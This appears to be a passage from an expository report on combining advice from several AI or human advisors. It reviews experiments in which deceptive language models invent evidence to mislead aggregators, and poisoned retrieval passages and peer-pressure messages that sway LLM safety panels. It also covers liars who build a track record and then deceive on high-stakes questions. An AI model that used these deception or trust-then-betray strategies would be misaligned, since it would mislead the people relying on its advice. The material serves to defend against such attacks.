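In *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025) tested a seven-model version of Mixture of Agents, a design that arranges language models in layers. Three models wrote arguments about a question, three more read those arguments and wrote new ones, and the seventh read the new arguments and chose the answer.

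The test used 500 hard, four-option multiple-choice questions about long passages that the final reader never saw. The researchers told the honest models the right answer and asked them to argue for it without stating it outright. In the version with the largest effect, each of these models saw only its own excerpt of the passage. With Mixtral-8x22B as the final reader, the system was right 92.8% of the time, compared with 37.9% when Mixtral answered without arguments.

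The researchers then made one second-layer model deceptive. They gave it a wrong answer to promote, told it to argue against the right one and allowed it to invent evidence. Accuracy fell to 44.3%, and the final reader chose the promoted answer on half of the questions. Two of the three texts the final reader received still came from honest models that had the right answer, so a majority vote among the three second-layer models would have chosen that answer every time.

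This was the most severe result with one deceptive model. The damage was smaller when every model except the final reader saw the whole passage, and it depended on the size of the final reader, here three versions of Llama 3.1:

| Final reader | All honest | One promoter | One opposer | Three opposers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 98.2% | 92.4% | 71.8% | 23.0% |
| 70 billion | 97.4% | 96.4% | 87.8% | 39.2% |
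| 405 billion | 99.0% | 97.6% | 91.8% | 43.0% |

An opposer is the deceptive model just described. A promoter gets the same instructions as an honest model, but the researchers tell it that a wrong answer is right. In this report's terms, the promoter is an honest advisor with false information. It did much less harm than the opposer. Most of the opposer's extra effect came from attacking the right answer, which an advisor who only votes can't do.

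In the last column, two of the opposers were in the first layer and one was in the second. The final reader again saw two texts from honest models, but those models had read the opposers' arguments first. With the 70-billion-parameter model as final reader, three opposers in the first layer cut accuracy to 23.2%, while three in the second layer cut it only to 64.2%. Opposers in the second layer had read honest arguments, which weakened their deceptions. When the researchers had them ignore those arguments, opposers did more harm the closer they were to the final reader.

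Wolf and colleagues also tested 805 open-ended requests, which have no answer to vote on. A judge model compared each response with one from GPT-4. The honest system won 49.2% of the time after an adjustment for length, and the system with one deceptive model won 37.9%. Llama 70B, the final reader, won 38.1% on its own, so one deceptive model cancelled the benefit of consulting the other six. On these requests, using a larger final reader didn't reduce the damage.

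### Taking the deceptive model out

Removing the deceptive model's text also removes what it knew about its own excerpt. To test whether removal still improves accuracy, the researchers gave the final reader only the other two texts. With Llama 70B as the final reader, accuracy rose by 15 points with a promoter and 26 with an opposer. With Mixtral, it rose by 26 and 45 points, respectively. In the worst case, accuracy recovered to about 89%, only three or four points below the fully honest system.

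The researchers knew which model to remove. As the discussion of leaving an advisor out showed, a decision maker who has to guess may remove an honest one. Wolf and colleagues therefore tried four defences that don't require knowing who is deceptive, using the worst case as the test:

| Defence | Accuracy | Promoted wrong answer chosen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 50% |
| Label the clusters and let the reader decide | 55% | 30% |
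| Answer from every subset, then vote | 61% | 31% |
| Answer from every subset, then drop the minority cluster | 80% | 9% |
| Drop the minority cluster of texts before reading | 82% | 8% |

In the subset method, the final reader answers the question once for each combination of the three texts: each alone, each pair, and all three together. The most common of the seven answers wins. The paper's name refers to the election of the Doge of Venice, which alternated voting with drawing lots so that no family could control the result. The defence can still fail, because the deceptive text appears in four of the seven combinations, and its answer would win 4–3 if it persuaded the reader every time.

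The clustering methods turn each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then sort the texts into two groups. The most accurate defence discards the smaller group of advisors' texts and shows the reader the rest. Another version, which needs more computation, clusters the seven answers from the subset method instead. On the open-ended requests, both versions restored the full benefit of the honest system.

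For this model, labelling the clusters was a poor substitute for removing the deceptive text. The labels gave the model the same information about which text was the odd one out, but with the deceptive text still in place it was right only 55% of the time, compared with 82% when the text was removed.

This experiment was an easy test for clustering because every honest model knew the right answer and argued for it. With three texts and two clusters, the method always discards one text, even if all three come from honest models. It would have discarded the lone bridge inspector's advice in the earlier example, and it would discard an honest advisor's text if the other two advisors colluded.

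### Newer tests

The models in these experiments date from 2024, and current ones are much stronger. Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) also used older models in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, which studied what persuades a model that reads others' opinions. One model read the opinions of five others and then answered the question itself. Most of the models tested in this role coped with one or two opinions written to mislead, but did much worse with three. When all five were misleading, Gemma 3 12B was right less than 10% of the time.

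These results are roughly what a majority vote would produce, but the readers also responded to how the opinions were written. When a single hostile model expanded its argument from one sentence to three paragraphs, the readers' accuracy usually fell. For Qwen2.5 14B, it fell by about 10 points on questions whose text contained enough information to answer them. Appeals to expertise and formal-looking logic also worked on this model, but not on the smaller 7B version. The larger model resisted weak opponents better but was more sensitive to style.

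Larger models seem to need less support to resist a wrong majority. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) showed models the answers of seven peers and varied how many opposed a wrong answer. Models with at least 27 billion parameters adopted the wrong answer 7.1% of the time when no peer opposed it, and less often with each additional peer who did. Models with up to 4 billion parameters adopted it 27.8% of the time when no peer opposed it and 25.2% when two did. Their rate dropped to 3.5% only when four of the seven peers opposed it, so they were close to just following the majority.

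*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) found that agreement among peers was better at misleading a model that had started with the right answer than at correcting one that had started with a wrong answer. Labels such as "expert" made models more likely to choose an answer, whether or not it was right. The paper recommends treating other models' answers as claims to check against the evidence rather than as votes.

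In the test with the most recent models, *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 usually rejected some kinds of forged record when they read the files themselves, but accepted them far more often when a weaker model read the files and reported back. A strong reader therefore protects the decision maker less if it sees only other advisors' summaries.

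*Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (Stan and Napoletano, 2026) compared taking a majority vote among three small models with having a stronger model, GPT-4.1 mini, read their arguments and answer. The small models first discussed each question for three rounds, with one or two of them instructed to argue for plausible wrong answers.

| Questions | One hostile: vote | One hostile: reader | Two hostile: vote | Two hostile: reader |
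|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false claims | 57.3% | 56.1% | 36.9% | 48.3% |
| Medical research, three options | 44.2% | 38.0% | 20.9% | 22.7% |
| General knowledge, four options | 67.1% | 73.3% | 43.3% | 66.1% |

With no hostile model, the vote was right on 73.4% of the true-or-false claims and the reader on 71.8%, so one hostile model lowered each score by about 16 points. The reader did worse than the vote on the medical questions and better on general knowledge. When two of the three advisors are hostile, a vote is unlikely to be right, but a reader can still side with the minority. The reader was also a stronger model than any of the advisors, so it may have known more of the general knowledge answers itself.

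The hostile models did some of their harm before anyone combined the answers, because honest models changed their answers during the discussion. Stan and Napoletano also tested a rule that ignores the arguments and weights each model's stated positions by its track record. With two hostile models and true-or-false claims, this rule was right 93.3% of the time when it used only the models' initial answers and 73.6% when it used the whole discussion.

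### Answering from each source separately

A language model can still be used to read the advice without being given all of it at once. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) proposes this for systems that search a collection of documents and give the passages they find to a model. If someone has planted a false passage, a model that reads all the passages together may base its whole answer on it. The paper's method, "isolate-then-aggregate", divides the passages into groups, has the model answer from each group alone, and combines the answers.

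Suppose a search returns ten passages, and the system puts them into five groups of two and produces one answer from each group. One false passage can then affect only one of the five answers, however persuasive it is, and two can affect at most two. Grouping therefore restores the fixed limit on each passage's influence that a vote provides and that is lost when one reader sees all the passages at once.

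For questions with short answers, the decision maker can check whether false passages could have changed the result. If at most k passages are false, they can affect at most k answers. Each changed answer can shift the lead by at most two votes, by moving a vote from the leader to the runner-up. So an answer that wins by more than 2k votes would also have won without the false passages. With one false passage, a 4–1 result is safe, but a 3–2 result might have gone the other way without it.

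Keeping the groups separate is essential. *PRA-RAG* (2026), a later method, draws overlapping sets of three texts from the eight that a search returns. One false text among the eight appears on average in 37.5% of the sets, still a minority, but with two false texts, about 64% of the sets would contain at least one. In the Doge experiment, the deceptive text reached four of seven answers because the subsets overlapped. If the final reader had answered from each of the three texts alone, the deceptive text would have reached only one answer in three.

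Separate answers are harder to combine when they are written in free text. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* gives the example of "Mount Everest", "Sagarmatha" and "Everest is the highest", which all answer the same question correctly but would be counted as different answers in a simple vote. Consensus sampling has the same difficulty with long answers. Isolation also fails when the answer depends on combining passages from different groups, as in the two-coin example. Larger groups reduce this problem but leave fewer separate answers to outvote a false one.

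The protection also disappears if all the readers see the same misleading message. *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (2026) had six models judge whether content was unsafe, then showed each one a message in which six simulated peers asserted the wrong label. The models never saw each other's votes, but the shared message could shift several of their judgments in the same direction, and the vote counted those changed judgments. A decision maker who asks several models the same question should therefore keep everyone else's opinion out of the prompt.

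### Debate against voting

In a multi-agent debate, several models answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. After a few rounds, a vote usually decides. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, asked how much of the benefit comes from the debate and how much from the vote. They ran five copies of a small model on seven sets of questions, including arithmetic, medicine and common sense. The average accuracies were:

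| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Majority vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Best version of debate | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Best version with a central reader | 66.7% | 60.9% |

Voting on the initial answers was the most accurate method for both models. In the method in the last row, one model combined the others' answers after each round, which was less accurate than asking a single model once. The difference was largest in arithmetic, where Qwen's vote was right 99% of the time and the versions with a central reader were right between 43% and 55% of the time.

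Choi and colleagues explain the result with a model of how agents revise their beliefs. Each agent's belief is represented by a bag of balls, with one colour for each possible answer. To answer, the agent draws a ball at random and puts it back. It then adds one ball of the matching colour for each of the panel's answers, including its own. If an agent starts with seven balls for the right answer and three for a wrong one, it is right 70% of the time. If the other four agents are equally accurate, an average of 3.5 of the five answers are right. The agent's expected share of balls for the right answer is then (7 + 3.5)/15, which is still 70%.

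In this model, debate moves agents toward right and wrong answers equally, so their accuracy is a martingale, meaning its expected future value equals its present value. The agents also grow more alike, which makes the final vote less useful. In the extreme case, they all repeat one agent picked at random, and the vote is no more accurate than a single agent.

If one of the five agents is captured and always gives the wrong answer, an honest agent receives an average of only 2.8 right answers in the first round. Its expected share of right balls falls from 70% to 65.3%, and then to 62.1% after a second round. In a vote without debate, the captured agent would have one vote but could not change the honest agents' answers.

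The model leaves out the main reason to debate, which is that agents might recognise a good argument. To measure how much this could help, Choi and colleagues ran a version in which any agent that gave the right answer kept it for the rest of the debate. Average accuracy for Qwen rose to about 83%, well above the vote. A real system could do this only if it already knew the answers, but the result shows how much debate could gain on questions where agents can check each other's work. A realistic substitute, in which agents keep any answer that matches the majority, did about as well as the vote.

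Other experiments on debate have had mixed results. In *Debate or Vote*, agents with different assigned roles, such as doctor and psychologist, did slightly better on medical questions by debating (84.2%) than by voting (82.4%). *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) found that debate among three agents added about one point of accuracy over voting for two of the three model families tested, with no clear gain for the third. But debate consistently increased the share of questions on which all three agents gave the same wrong answer, so a decision maker can rely less on disagreement to reveal errors.

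Some of the apparent benefit of debate comes from letting models think again. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B was right on 66.7% of a set of hard questions when it reviewed its own answers alone and on 60.7% when it debated copies of itself. Mixing stronger and weaker models doesn't reliably prevent debate from lowering accuracy. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, found that accuracy could fall during a debate even when the stronger models outnumbered the weaker ones, because models often gave up right answers to agree with their peers.

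Unlike a vote, a debate can overturn a mistaken consensus. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) measured how often models did this on logic problems. Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected a wrong consensus 34.4% of the time and GPT-5 mini 30.0%, but the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so only 3.6% of the time. These corrections were rare but contributed more to final accuracy than any other kind of change. If stronger models make them more often, debate among today's best models may be more useful than these experiments suggest.

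The best evidence for letting a model read all the advice comes from questions where the reasoning matters. *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble* (2026) compared majority votes with models that read and summarised the advisors' reasoning. The best summarising method was more accurate than voting on competition mathematics and a hard multiple-choice test, and about as accurate on a yes-or-no task. When a question has many possible answers, the right one may get too few votes to win but still come with reasoning that a reader can follow. None of the advisors in this comparison was trying to deceive the reader.

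### When nobody checks the whole

AI systems also compartmentalise work by dividing a task among agents and combining the results. Problems that appear only in the combined result may not be any agent's responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied this in teams where every agent was cooperative and none was compromised.

In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. The researchers compared one agent working alone with a team of a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's.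 The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for two weaker models.

Better models don't always make worse teams. In a second task, agents built a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, and Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 points for the other models. A decision maker therefore can't predict how a team will behave from how one agent behaves or how the same team did on another task.

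Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem for someone else. They used a model to check whether any agent in each run had tested the whole program, noticed that it was missing patients and tried to fix it. Teams did each of these less often than single agents. Across models, the single agent scored 24 points higher than the team, but the difference shrank to 4 points after the researchers accounted for these behaviours. This explanation fitted the news recommender less well.

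Neither having agents review each other's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped. The most reliable solution was to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start and to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any part of it. On the sepsis task, this raised the team's score by 32 points, to slightly above the single agent's. A decision maker who divides a question among advisors should likewise have someone examine the combined answer. But because that person can change everything, an attacker would most want to capture them, as with the chair who sets everyone's weights.

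### People with one, three or five AI advisors

People who read several recommendations can also either count them or judge them. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, ran an experiment in Japan with 348 people. Each person made 50 yes-or-no predictions about one of three subjects: whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want to see a speed-dating partner again. Each time, they made an initial prediction, read AI advisors' recommendations and reasons, and then gave a final answer.

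In the main part of the experiment, 260 people had one, three or five advisors. Each advisor was a simple statistical model that was right on exactly 35 of the 50 cases, or 70%, with an explanation written by GPT-4o. People's initial predictions were right 64% of the time on average. On income, final accuracy averaged 70.6% with one advisor and 73.7% with three. On dating, median final accuracy was 64% with one advisor and 68% with three. The difference on reoffending was not significant, and five advisors were not significantly better than one on any subject.

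These gains are small compared with what the advice could have provided. A majority vote of three independent advisors with this accuracy would be right 78.4% of the time, although these advisors' errors were probably linked because the researchers trained them all on the same data. On dating, the typical person would have done better by copying any one of the advisors on every question.

How much people changed their minds depended on whether the advisors agreed. The table shows how often people with three advisors responded in each way when they had initially disagreed with the majority:

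| | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to a right answer, advisors unanimous | 90% | 54% | 59% |
| Switched to a right answer, advisors split 2–1 | 46% | 31% | 37% |
| Kept a right answer, advisors unanimous | 21% | 42% | 32% |
| Kept a right answer, advisors split 2–1 | 60% | 75% | 65% |

One dissenting advisor made people much more likely to keep a right answer when the majority was wrong, but less likely to accept a right answer from the majority. On a panel of three, a hostile advisor can't outvote two honest advisors who agree, but it may keep people from taking their advice by disagreeing. The dissent in this experiment was accidental, and the advisors may have split on harder questions, so a deliberate dissenter might have a different effect.

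With five advisors, people who disagreed with a 3–2 majority switched to its answer 30% of the time on income, 21% on reoffending and 28% on dating. People who disagreed with a single advisor switched 54%, 33% and 43% of the time. If the advisors were independent, a 3–2 majority would be as reliable as one advisor, so people gave a close majority too little weight relative to a single recommendation. Their accuracy did not improve significantly after reading evenly divided advice, and their confidence fell.

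Unanimous advice raised people's confidence on every subject. Some said they followed the majority because it was more likely to be right, while others felt pressure to go along. The other 88 people had advisors with names, faces and a conversational tone, but this made no significant difference to accuracy or to how often people switched.

Tsuchiya and Baba warn that someone could manufacture a majority by copying an AI. Three copies of one advisor always agree and are no more reliable than that advisor alone, but a person who sees only their advice can't tell them from three independent advisors who agree. In the income task, people who disagreed with a unanimous panel of three switched 84% of the time, compared with 54% for a single advisor. An attacker who controls one AI could therefore gain influence by presenting it under three names, without improving its arguments.

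## Learning whom to trust over repeated decisions

A decision maker who asks the same advisors many questions, and learns the right answer after each one, can give more weight to the advisors who have been right. Setting log-odds weights from a track record assumes that each advisor's competence stays the same. A compromised advisor can be accurate for a year and then start lying, so the decision maker needs a method that doesn't depend on this assumption.

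### The multiplicative-weights rule

Arora, Hazan and Kale (2012), in *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, survey a family of such methods that researchers in several fields discovered independently. The simplest, for yes-or-no questions, works as follows:

1. Give every advisor a weight of 1.
2. On each question, add up the weights on each side and choose the answer with the larger total.
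3. After learning the right answer, multiply the weight of every advisor who was wrong by 1−η. The penalty η is a fixed number no greater than ½.

Here is the rule over three rounds with five advisors and a penalty of ½, so that each mistake halves an advisor's weight:

| Round | Right answer | Advisors saying yes (total weight) | Advisors saying no (total weight) | Rule's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
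| 1 | Yes | A, B (2) | C, D, E (3) | No |
| 2 | No | C, D, E (1.5) | A, B (2) | No |
| 3 | Yes | A (1) | B, C, D, E (1.75) | No |

The first round is an ordinary majority vote, and the majority is wrong. The weights of C, D and E drop to ½ each, so A and B outvote them in the second round. In the third round, A alone is right but doesn't have enough weight to win. The rule has now made two mistakes, a simple majority would have made three, and A has made none. B's weight falls to ½ and the weights of C, D and E fall to ⅛ each. These add up to 0.875, so A, whose weight is still 1, outweighs the other four combined from the fourth round until it makes a mistake.

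If an advisor makes m mistakes and there are n advisors, the number of mistakes M that the rule makes is limited by

M ≤ 2(1+η)m + (2 ln n)/η

This holds for every advisor, including whichever turns out to be the best. The proof uses the total weight, which starts at n. Whenever the rule is wrong, at least half the weight was on the wrong side, so the total shrinks by at least a fraction η/2. An advisor with m mistakes has a weight of (1−η)ᵐ. If the rule made far more mistakes than that advisor, the total would be smaller than this one weight, which is impossible. The proof doesn't require independent errors, and the right answers may even depend on the current weights.

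The factor of two arises because the rule is predictable. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) gives the example of two advisors, one who always says yes and one who always says no. An opponent who can work out the rule's next answer can make it wrong every time, although one of the two advisors is right at least half the time. The decision maker can avoid this by randomly choosing which advisor to follow, with probabilities proportional to their weights. The expected number of mistakes is then at most (1+η)m + (ln n)/η.

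Suppose the best of five advisors is wrong on 300 of 1,000 questions. With a well-chosen penalty of about 7%, the randomised rule makes at most 344 mistakes on average. Its regret, the difference between its average error rate and that of the best advisor in hindsight, is at most 4.4 percentage points. Over 100,000 questions, with the same error rate for the best advisor and a smaller penalty, the regret is at most 0.44 points.

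### The best advisor or the best committee

This guarantee compares the rule with the best single advisor, not with what the advisors could achieve together. If all five advisors in the running example are honest, the randomised rule is right 70% of the time, because it always follows one of them, while an equal vote is right 83.7% of the time.

The version without randomness starts as an equal vote, but the weights gradually become unequal. Suppose three advisors have competences of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7. After 100 questions they have made about 20, 30 and 30 mistakes. Even if each mistake reduces an advisor's weight by only 10%, the best advisor has almost three times the weight of either of the others, so it outweighs them combined and decides alone. From then on the rule is right 80% of the time, while an equal vote would be right 82.6% of the time. Log-odds weights don't have this problem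 because they depend on an advisor's rate of mistakes, which settles down, rather than the total number, which keeps growing.

Liu and Etesami (2025), in *Online Mixture of Experts*, aim for the best committee instead. One of their two methods looks for the group that votes best with equal weights. They show that if the advisors' errors are independent, this group always consists of the K most competent advisors for some K, so the method doesn't need to test every combination. It starts with everyone and keeps an estimate of each advisor's competence, with a margin of error. When one advisor's estimated range lies entirely below another's, the method checks whether the committee would vote better without the weaker advisor and those ranked below it, and if so, drops them permanently. The other method keeps all the advisors and recalculates the best voting weights in every round.

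Liu and Etesami prove that for both methods, the average regret per question, measured against the best committee, falls to zero over time. In a simulation with 20 advisors, the elimination method was right 98.0% of the time, compared with 99.2% for the best committee, which had nine members. With five language models answering common-sense questions, the elimination method settled on three models and was right 81.0% of the time, compared with 66.4% for a general-purpose search algorithm. A comparison with the best single model would have been more useful.

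Learning how accurate each advisor is takes many questions. By the paper's formula, about 3,500 are enough to distinguish, with 95% confidence, an advisor that is right 80% of the time from one that is right 70% of the time. The method also assumes that an advisor's competence doesn't change. An advisor that has been right on 90% of 3,500 questions could lie 1,000 times in a row before its overall accuracy fell to 70%.

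### A liar who knows the rule

Two papers study an advisor who tries to defeat the multiplicative-weights rule. In their model, an honest advisor is right with probability p on each question, while a malicious advisor knows the right answer, the rule and p. Both advisors start with equal weight. The decision maker's forecast is the weighted average of their votes, and the loss is the distance between the forecast and the right answer.

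Etesami, Kiyavash and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System with a Malicious Expert*, first consider a liar that has to fix its whole plan in advance. They prove that no such plan does more harm in the long run than lying every time. The average loss then approaches 1−p, where p is how often the honest advisor is right. This is the same loss as following the honest advisor alone, or 0.20 if that advisor is right 80% of the time. If each mistake halves an advisor's weight, a constant liar adds only about 1.3 mistakes in total, however long it goes on. The researchers nonetheless conclude that the rule isn't very robust, since a naive liar does almost as much harm as a clever one.

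A lying expert who adapts to events can do lasting harm. Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang (2020) prove in *Malicious Experts Versus the Multiplicative Weights Algorithm in Online Prediction* that such an expert can push the long-run loss above 1−p, but not above 1−p². When p is 0.8, that means a loss of more than 0.20 and at most 0.36.

In their example of a successful plan, the liar lies when it has a lot of weight and tells the truth when it has less. Suppose each mistake halves an advisor's weight, and the two advisors have equal weight. The liar lies until the honest advisor is right on the same question. The forecast on that question is off by ½, the liar's share of the weight. That share then falls to ⅓, and the liar tells the truth until the honest advisor makes a mistake. On that question, the liar's vote improves the forecast by ⅓, and the two advisors then have equal weight again. Compared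 with following the honest advisor throughout, the decision maker has a net loss of ½ − ⅓ = ⅙.

With p at 0.8, this cycle takes 6.25 questions on average, so the long-run loss is 0.227. In general, a cycle takes 1/(p(1−p)) questions on average. The net loss per cycle is a difference between two shares of the weight, so it is always less than 1, and the extra loss per question is therefore less than p(1−p). Adding this to 1−p gives the upper limit of 1−p². The loss comes close to that limit only if a single mistake cuts an advisor's share of the weight from almost all to almost none. With halving and equal starting weights, the liar can't raise the long-run loss above 0.227.

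A smaller penalty makes these cycles less useful to the liar. If each mistake reduces an advisor's weight by 1%, the liar's share moves only between 50% and 49.7%, and the long-run loss is 0.2004. But the decision maker is then slower to discount an advisor who always lies, and such an advisor adds about 69 mistakes instead of 1.3.

Bayraktar and colleagues combine the advantages of both with a penalty that starts harsh and shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of questions so far. This brings the long-run loss per question back to 1−p. Over 10,000 questions with p at 0.8, the rule loses at most about 118 more than the honest advisor's expected 2,000. *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice* (2020) finds that a similar adaptive rule is also optimal when an adversary corrupts the advisors' results, whatever the amount of corruption.

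The reduced penalty has to apply to an advisor's whole record, as it does in the theorem that Bayraktar and colleagues rely on. The update formula in their paper instead applies each round's penalty only to that round's mistakes, so early mistakes count for more than later ones. A liar could exploit this by telling the truth on 10,000 questions and then lying on the next 5,600. It would keep nearly all the weight almost to the end, and the average loss would be about 0.36. If the current penalty applies to the whole record, the liar loses its lead after about 2,500 lies, and the average loss up to that point is about 0.20.

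These results assume that the attacker knows the right answers. Etesami and colleagues show that an attacker who knows nothing about the answers can do no better than guess at random. They also simulated four honest advisors and one liar, and found about the same loss as with one liar and a single honest advisor given the combined weight of the four. But the four honest advisors answered by coin flip, so the simulation doesn't show how competent advisors would do.

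### When one decision matters more than the rest

In all of these figures, every mistake counts the same, however important the decision. A liar who tells the truth 10,000 times and then lies 2,500 times leaves the decision maker no worse off than the honest advisor would, but only if the later decisions matter no more than the earlier ones.

Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models someone deciding whether to trust a person whose motives are uncertain. People become credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information, so even an enemy has a reason to do so for a while. At some point, the enemy gains more by using that reputation to deceive. Suppose an advisor will answer nine questions worth 1 each and then one worth 100. An enemy who lies on the first question gains 1 but may never be believed again, while one who answers the first nine honestly gives up at most 9 for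 a chance to gain 100 by lying on the last.

The decision maker therefore learns little from the first nine answers. If there is a 20% chance that the advisor is an enemy, and every enemy would tell the truth on small questions, the chance stays at 20% however many of them the advisor answers correctly. If half of all enemies would have lied at least once in the first nine answers, nine correct answers lower the chance to 11%. Answers to small questions can show whether an advisor is competent, but they are evidence of loyalty only if an enemy would have been tempted to lie.

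People often fail to consider that an adviser may tell the truth to gain trust and then lie when it matters most. In *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, Ettinger and Jehiel (2021) had participants send and receive messages over several rounds, one of which counted for more than the others. In several versions, malevolent senders used the following strategy about 25% of the time: they told the truth until the key round and then lied. This paid better than any other observed strategy. Most receivers were not cautious in the key round if the sender hadn't lied before.

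*Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is more reassuring about advisors who give numerical scores. It shows that an adversary can keep as much weight as truthful advisors only if its average bias stays within twice the normal level of noise, and concludes that such an adversary is effectively harmless. But an adversary could stay within that limit while being heavily biased on one important question and almost unbiased on the rest.

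The decision maker could make penalties proportional to the stakes, since the guarantee for multiplicative weights also covers losses of different sizes. But the fixed term in the guarantee then grows with the largest stake. With five advisors and a penalty of ½, that term alone is 3.2 times the largest possible loss, so the guarantee gives no protection on a one-off major decision.

Who sets the stakes also matters. Atakan and colleagues (2020) describe an investor who decides how much to save before hearing a financial advisor's recommendation, and an advisor who controls which investments the client can choose. An investor can keep the sums small until they trust the advisor. A hostile advisor who controls the choices can wait until the client trusts them and then present the largest investment.

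### Limiting influence to the credit earned

*Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) addresses this problem for websites that recommend articles or films based on users' ratings. Someone can promote an item by creating many fake accounts to rate it highly. The paper's method, the influence limiter, measures how much each rating changed the site's prediction and whether the change made it more accurate. Raters gain credit for improving predictions and lose it for making them worse. On the next item, the limiter reduces a rater's influence so that the harm the rating could do doesn't exceed the rater's credit.

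The influence limiter gives every account a starting credit of c/n, where n is the number of fake accounts the site's operators want to withstand and c is the total damage they will accept. An attacker can do more damage than c only by first doing at least as much good. Unlike the trimmed mean, which limits influence on a single question, the influence limiter doesn't require a majority of honest raters.

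The same idea works for a panel of advisors. Suppose the decision maker's forecast is always 50% before an advisor speaks, and harm is measured in squared error. To limit the total harm from ten fake advisors to 0.1, the decision maker starts each advisor with a credit of 0.01, which lets it move the forecast by only about one percentage point. Each time an advisor is right, its credit nearly doubles. After eight right answers in a row, it can move the forecast all the way to 0% or 100%. If the decision maker prepares for a hundred fake advisors instead of ten, an advisor needs only three more right answers to have that much influence.

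The protection requires this waiting period, during which the decision maker makes little use of even a good advisor's advice. Resnick and Sami prove that the information lost from each honest rater grows at most in proportion to log(n/c). They also prove that every method with the same protection loses at least this much in the worst case, up to a constant factor. At first, nobody can tell an informed advisor from a lucky guesser, so a method has to limit both. If an attacker can create unlimited fake accounts, a method that protects against all of them has to ignore every advisor.

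Measuring credit by what is at stake also limits the damage Sobel's enemy can do. An advisor who has helped on nine questions worth 1 each can do at most about 9 units of damage on the question worth 100. But an honest advisor with the same record would also have little influence on that question, where good advice would be worth the most.

Resnick and Sami's measure counts only a rating's immediate effect on the prediction, so a rater can still do harm by misleading those who come later. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* describes a later protocol for communities whose members decide whether to deal with one another. The protocol limits the damage from each malicious or incompetent user, and its worst-case loss per user doesn't depend on the number of users.

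### Asking for the truth when advisors disagree

Sometimes a decision maker can pay to find out the right answer before acting, for example by ordering a laboratory test. They can then save the tests for when the advisors disagree. Suppose one of the five advisors is always right, but the decision maker doesn't know which. They keep a list of the advisors who have never been wrong. If everyone on the list agrees, they follow that answer. If not, they pay for the test and cross off whoever was wrong.

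Each test removes at least one advisor, so the decision maker runs at most four tests. The decision maker also never makes a mistake, because the reliable advisor is always on the list and an answer goes unchecked only if that advisor agrees with it. Computer scientists call this approach "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning, because the system answers only when it has enough evidence and otherwise outputs "I don't know."

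Under KWIK, an enemy gains nothing by telling the truth until a large question comes up, because a good record only keeps an advisor on the list and never lets it outvote another. If the enemy tells the truth on nine small questions and then lies on the large one, the reliable advisor disagrees and the decision maker checks. The multiplicative-weights rule could go wrong on the large question, because the enemy's good record would give its vote as much weight as the reliable advisor's.

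The weakness is the assumption that one advisor is always right. If the best advisor may be wrong up to b times, the decision maker should cross off an advisor only after it has made b+1 mistakes. With five advisors, this requires at most 5(b+1)−1 tests, or 19 if b is 3. Up to b mistakes can then go unnoticed, because the remaining advisors may all agree with the best advisor when it is wrong.

This approach would save few tests with the advisors in the running example, because five honest advisors who are each right 70% of the time disagree on 83% of questions. Crossing advisors off after a few mistakes would soon eliminate all of them. If each were right 99% of the time and their errors were independent, they would disagree on about 5% of questions.

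When advisors give probabilities instead of definite answers, one observation rarely proves anyone wrong. The decision maker can choose to ask for the truth only when the forecasts differ by more than some margin ε. The number of requests grows roughly in proportion to the number of advisors divided by ε², so halving the margin requires about four times as many.

Testing one question at a time can also miss errors in how the answers fit together. Suppose exactly one of two suppliers will deliver late, and nobody can tell which. An advisor that gives each a 50% chance of being late will pass any test of the separate forecasts. But if it treats the two as independent, it gives a 25% chance that both will be late, which can't happen. A decision maker who relies on joint forecasts has to test those too, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of questions.

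## Advisors and voters who respond to the rule

In the previous sections, attackers adapted to the decision maker's rule, while honest advisors always reported what they believed. Honest people may have reasons to adapt too. A panel member who wants the panel to be right can sometimes help by voting against their own evidence, and an advisor with a mild bias may tell the truth or lie depending on the arrangement.

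### What a pivotal vote reveals

A member deciding how to vote need only consider the cases where their vote is pivotal, meaning that it would change the outcome. A vote is pivotal only when the others have voted in a particular way, and how they voted is evidence about the truth. Austen-Smith and Banks showed in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* that it may therefore be irrational for all members to vote sincerely, even when they all want the same thing.

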